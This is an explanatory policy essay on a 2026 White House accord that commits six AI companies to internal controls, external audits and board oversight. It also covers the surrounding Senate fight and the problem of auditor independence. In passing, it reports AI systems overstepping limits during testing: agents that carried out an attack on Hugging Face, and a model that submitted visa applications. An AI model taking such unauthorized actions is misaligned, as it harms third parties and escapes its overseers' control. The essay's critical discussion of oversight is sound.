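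On September 21, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, made a more specific request at the UN General Assembly, asking for compulsory tests and independent reviews of the most advanced models, according to New Vision. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to the pace of development, did not sign the declaration, and neither did Britain, Russia or France. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by mid-October campaigners had also launched Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

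A company has a reason to prefer a rule that binds everyone over a pause of its own. A company two months ahead of its nearest rival would fall a month behind if it alone stopped for three months, but it would keep its lead if a law stopped both. The main objection in Washington was that a Chinese developer outside the law would gain three months on both companies.

Trump made that objection on September 29. He promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, which he expected to matter more than the industrial revolution, and said there was no second place in the contest with China, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. The two countries had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but Trump did not want to cooperate much further because the United States was ahead. Vice President JD Vance stressed that the administration preferred working with AI companies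 to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang denied that innovation and safety were in conflict, arguing that the companies were also building technology to make AI safer.

The argument about China depends on how far ahead the United States is. Trump said it was "leading by a lot", and if so, a short slowdown would put its lead at less risk than if it were barely ahead. His supporters could answer that nobody can measure the lead precisely and that a short pause may be hard to end. Huang's argument is weaker, because that summer's incidents came from companies that had large safety teams but were testing models faster than they could contain them. Citing the New York Times, Duball reports that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the models' cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging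 Face and that the company ignored those concerns.

Sceptics also had reason to ask who would gain from a slowdown. The leading companies would keep their positions, and smaller competitors would have less chance to catch up. This doesn't make the warnings false, but it is a reason to examine the details of any slowdown those companies propose.

### What the six companies signed

On September 29, more than 30 people, most of them technology executives, had lunch with Trump at the White House. Six of them signed a document with him: Amodei for Anthropic, Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Trump published it that evening as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is less than 400 words long.

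Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the accord.

- The first layer is "robust internal controls" that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
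- The second is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure somebody fixes any problems.
- The third is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same controls from outside.
- The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all the others and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

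The design closely resembles financial reporting. At a large company, managers run the accounting controls, internal auditors check those controls, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a committee of directors oversees the process. Executives and investors already understand this arrangement, which is an advantage. In finance, though, the law requires most of it, and executives who lie about financial results can go to prison.

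The accord has no such law behind it. It sets no penalty for a company that skips a layer and names nobody to enforce it. Audit results go to the company's own board, and the accord does not require the company to publish them. On disclosure, it requires less than the 2023 commitments, in which companies promised to publish the capabilities, limits and safety test results of each major new model. The word "should" weakens the accord further, although the signatories committed themselves to the four steps whether or not lawmakers adopt them.

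Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that he expected the companies to be "policing each other". But under the accord's text, companies do not inspect one another and do not have to show rivals their audits. The nuclear operators who founded INPO did inspect one another, backed by a federal regulator that could close a plant.

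Musk described the deal as executives "grading each other's homework", which is slightly generous because each company will hire its own auditor. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" He thought an audit was the most powerful tool in the document but would not prevent incidents like those of the summer.

Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of the measures in some form or had previously promised them. Zuckerberg said the leaders had drafted the principles themselves. This helps explain why the companies could sign so quickly, and it makes the accord weak evidence that anyone changed their plans.

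The accord applies during training as well as deployment. This is one of its strengths, because the incidents of 2026 happened in companies' own tests, before any customer was involved. A rule that covered only releases would not have applied to them.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the White House commitments in 2023. Both develop their own models, and both have invested in other developers: Microsoft owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. No Chinese or European developer took part. David Sacks called the meeting, which involved one government and six companies, "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence", after the 1944 conference of 44 countries.

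### The bill that failed the same day

While the executives were signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing a bill that would have required developers to open their models to government examination 45 days before release. Trump's June order had made such access voluntary and limited it to 30 days.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked the bill by objecting to a request for *unanimous consent*, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The sponsor can still take the bill through the ordinary process of committee and debate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to proceed. Senators often request unanimous consent for bills they expect someone to block, because it makes an opponent object in public.

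Cruz's objection fits a position he has held for years. He led the Senate effort in 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, and he argues that heavy regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. On that view, a fixed wait of more than six weeks would set American developers back, because a new model can overtake another within months and a developer in China would not have to wait. The government would also hold the most valuable software in the country, while its main testing body had an annual budget of only $10 million.

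Warner's side has good answers to some of these objections. The rule would have given officials access, which would not by itself have let them stop a release, and companies could have used the 45 days to finish their own tests. Every American competitor would have faced the same wait. Officials had already delayed GPT-5.6 by private request, and with a published rule OpenAI would have known in advance what to expect. But the rule would still have slowed releases, and a requirement that applied to every minor update would have been hard to defend.

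A law about release dates would also have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. Warner's bill and the accord therefore addressed different dangers. The bill would have required companies to let officials examine finished models, while the accord relies on companies to monitor their own models during development.

### From October to the first deadlines

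At the White House, Trump had suggested that about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would help lead it. Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

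The FTC's place on the task force may matter because the commission can sue companies that deceive the public. A company that announced an independent audit and never commissioned one might be guilty of deception. This is the closest the accord comes to a legal penalty, but it would depend on the FTC's willingness to sue, and a promise about what companies "should" do is easier to defend in court than a flat statement of fact.

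A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, and this prompted the task force's first "action" (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Within days the force had formally adopted its charter (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and started a 120-day clock. It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord gives the force no power to fine anyone, whereas in California a large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident breaks a state law.

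On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still described the accord as "nonbinding". The White House then published the commitments, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists them in full.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
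|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check. By New Year, outsiders will be able to ask each of the six companies for its auditor's name and its roadmap, just as they could ask for the safety frameworks promised in Seoul. The last commitment is only an aim, and the accord does not specify when the auditors must finish their work or whether anyone outside will see it.

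The deadlines are also in an odd order. A company must hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the audit. Starting early could help if the auditor points out gaps in a draft, but an auditor that helps write the standards will later be judging its own work.

Vice chairs Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael attended the December meeting with Clayton. Kupor came to government from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that helps fund the campaign for a light federal standard. Michael, who signed the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic in March, now helps supervise the company's safety promises while his department still treats it as a supply-chain risk. It would be awkward for Anthropic to give this group a report criticizing the company's controls, even if the auditor had done nothing wrong.

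### An auditor whom the company pays

Under the accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. A company that dislikes one firm's questions can hire another, so an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to avoid upsetting it. This can influence even an honest auditor, because many findings are matters of judgement.

The best-known failure involved the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million in 2000 from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required independent directors to choose a listed company's auditor, barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect auditors.

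An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the way auditors are paid can affect what they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favorable report.

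The accord has none of these protections. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that it calls the auditor "independent" without defining the word. The accord also doesn't specify who is qualified to do the work or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may perform them, but her argument is still sound and matches the experience of other industries.

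Desai gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, tests only within it and issues a favourable report, which customers may take as approval of the whole system. The problem gets worse if the same firm helped to design the controls. She wants auditors to disclose their business relationships with a company before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent review of their work. They would also need enough access to the evidence and the freedom to report bad news.

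For frontier AI, access is probably the hardest of these to secure. An auditor that sees only the documents a company selects cannot tell whether a monitoring system misses things. The auditor would need to examine logs, question staff and try to get past the controls itself, ideally on models the company has not released. The European code of practice already describes this kind of access for outside evaluators, so the signatories would not have to invent it.

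Expertise is also scarce. Few people outside the developers know how to test a frontier model, and many who do have worked for a developer or may want to. Traditional audit firms know how to gather evidence and resist pressure from clients but know less about how models behave. Combining the two kinds of expertise is a partial answer. Desai describes a recent joint product from AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, that pairs a standard security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

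The Gujarat results suggest a stronger remedy, which is to have someone other than the company choose the auditor. The six signatories could pay into a common fund, and a body such as CAISI could assign the auditors and recheck a sample of their findings. Publishing at least a summary of each audit report would let customers and rival researchers spot a weak one. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license auditors, which would address their competence but still let the company choose its auditor.

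The board committee is another check, but its value differs between companies. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so directors who ordered an expensive delay would be opposing the person who can replace them.

### What was asked and what was given

The accord partly meets only one of the requests below, the call for tests and independent reviews.

| Request | Who made it | What the accord provides |
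|---|---|---|
| Slower development at the frontier | Amodei and other developers | Nothing about pace |
| Mandatory tests and independent reviews | More than 20 governments | Independent assessment, by an auditor the company chooses |
| Compulsory access 45 days before release | Senator Warner | Nothing about access or release dates |
| A lawful power to block unsafe models | Anthropic, in June | Nothing |
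| An international agreement to slow down | Team Human | Nothing; it has only American signatories |

Amodei signed the accord anyway and called it "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei had little to lose by signing, since Anthropic already did much of what the text describes, and refusing would have reopened a conflict with an administration that had only recently declared the company trustworthy. But his signature also let Trump present the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down as a supporter of self-policing.

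### A first step or a way to release pressure

Supporters can point to the accord's text, which says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord would not be the only thing the companies ever did. The safety frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily later became legal requirements in California and the EU, and audits could follow the same path. If six companies hire auditors this winter, lawmakers can learn what an audit costs, what access it needs and which questions it can answer before they write a rule. California's legislature had no such experience to draw on in 2025, when it removed compulsory audits from SB 53.

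Londono (2026), writing from a libertarian point of view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards an industry standard, though one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom innovation needs, including innovation in safety. Even Barbry, who doubted that the accord would work, said voluntary codes of this kind "cannot simply be brushed aside" when calls for regulation are growing. A company that publicly accepts a duty to audit its controls gives a court or a legislator a commitment to hold it to later.

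Critics think the accord mainly made a law seem less urgent. It came five weeks before the midterm elections, when most Americans were worried about AI and many communities were fighting new data centres. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harm. The industry's political donations add to the suspicion. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

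House Speaker Mike Johnson, who stood beside Trump at the announcement, gave the critics more evidence. He called the accord a "statement of principles" that set expectations, and said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report. He also described consensus in Congress as "elusive", and the accord gave lawmakers who could not agree on a bill something to cite instead.

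Warner's bill failed on the same day, but Cruz would very probably have objected to it even if the executives had not attended the lunch. A contested bill almost never passes by unanimous consent, and Trump had opposed new federal rules for AI companies long before the lunch. The accord may therefore have reduced political pressure that would not have produced a law in 2026 anyway. Its effect on the next Congress is harder to predict, because newly elected members who want to regulate will hear that the companies are already hiring auditors.

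The European code worked because the duties behind it were already law. The accord's four layers are not yet law, and it sets no date for enacting them and no consequence if the audits disappoint. A company that wants to avoid legislation has a reason to do just enough by January to make the system appear to work.
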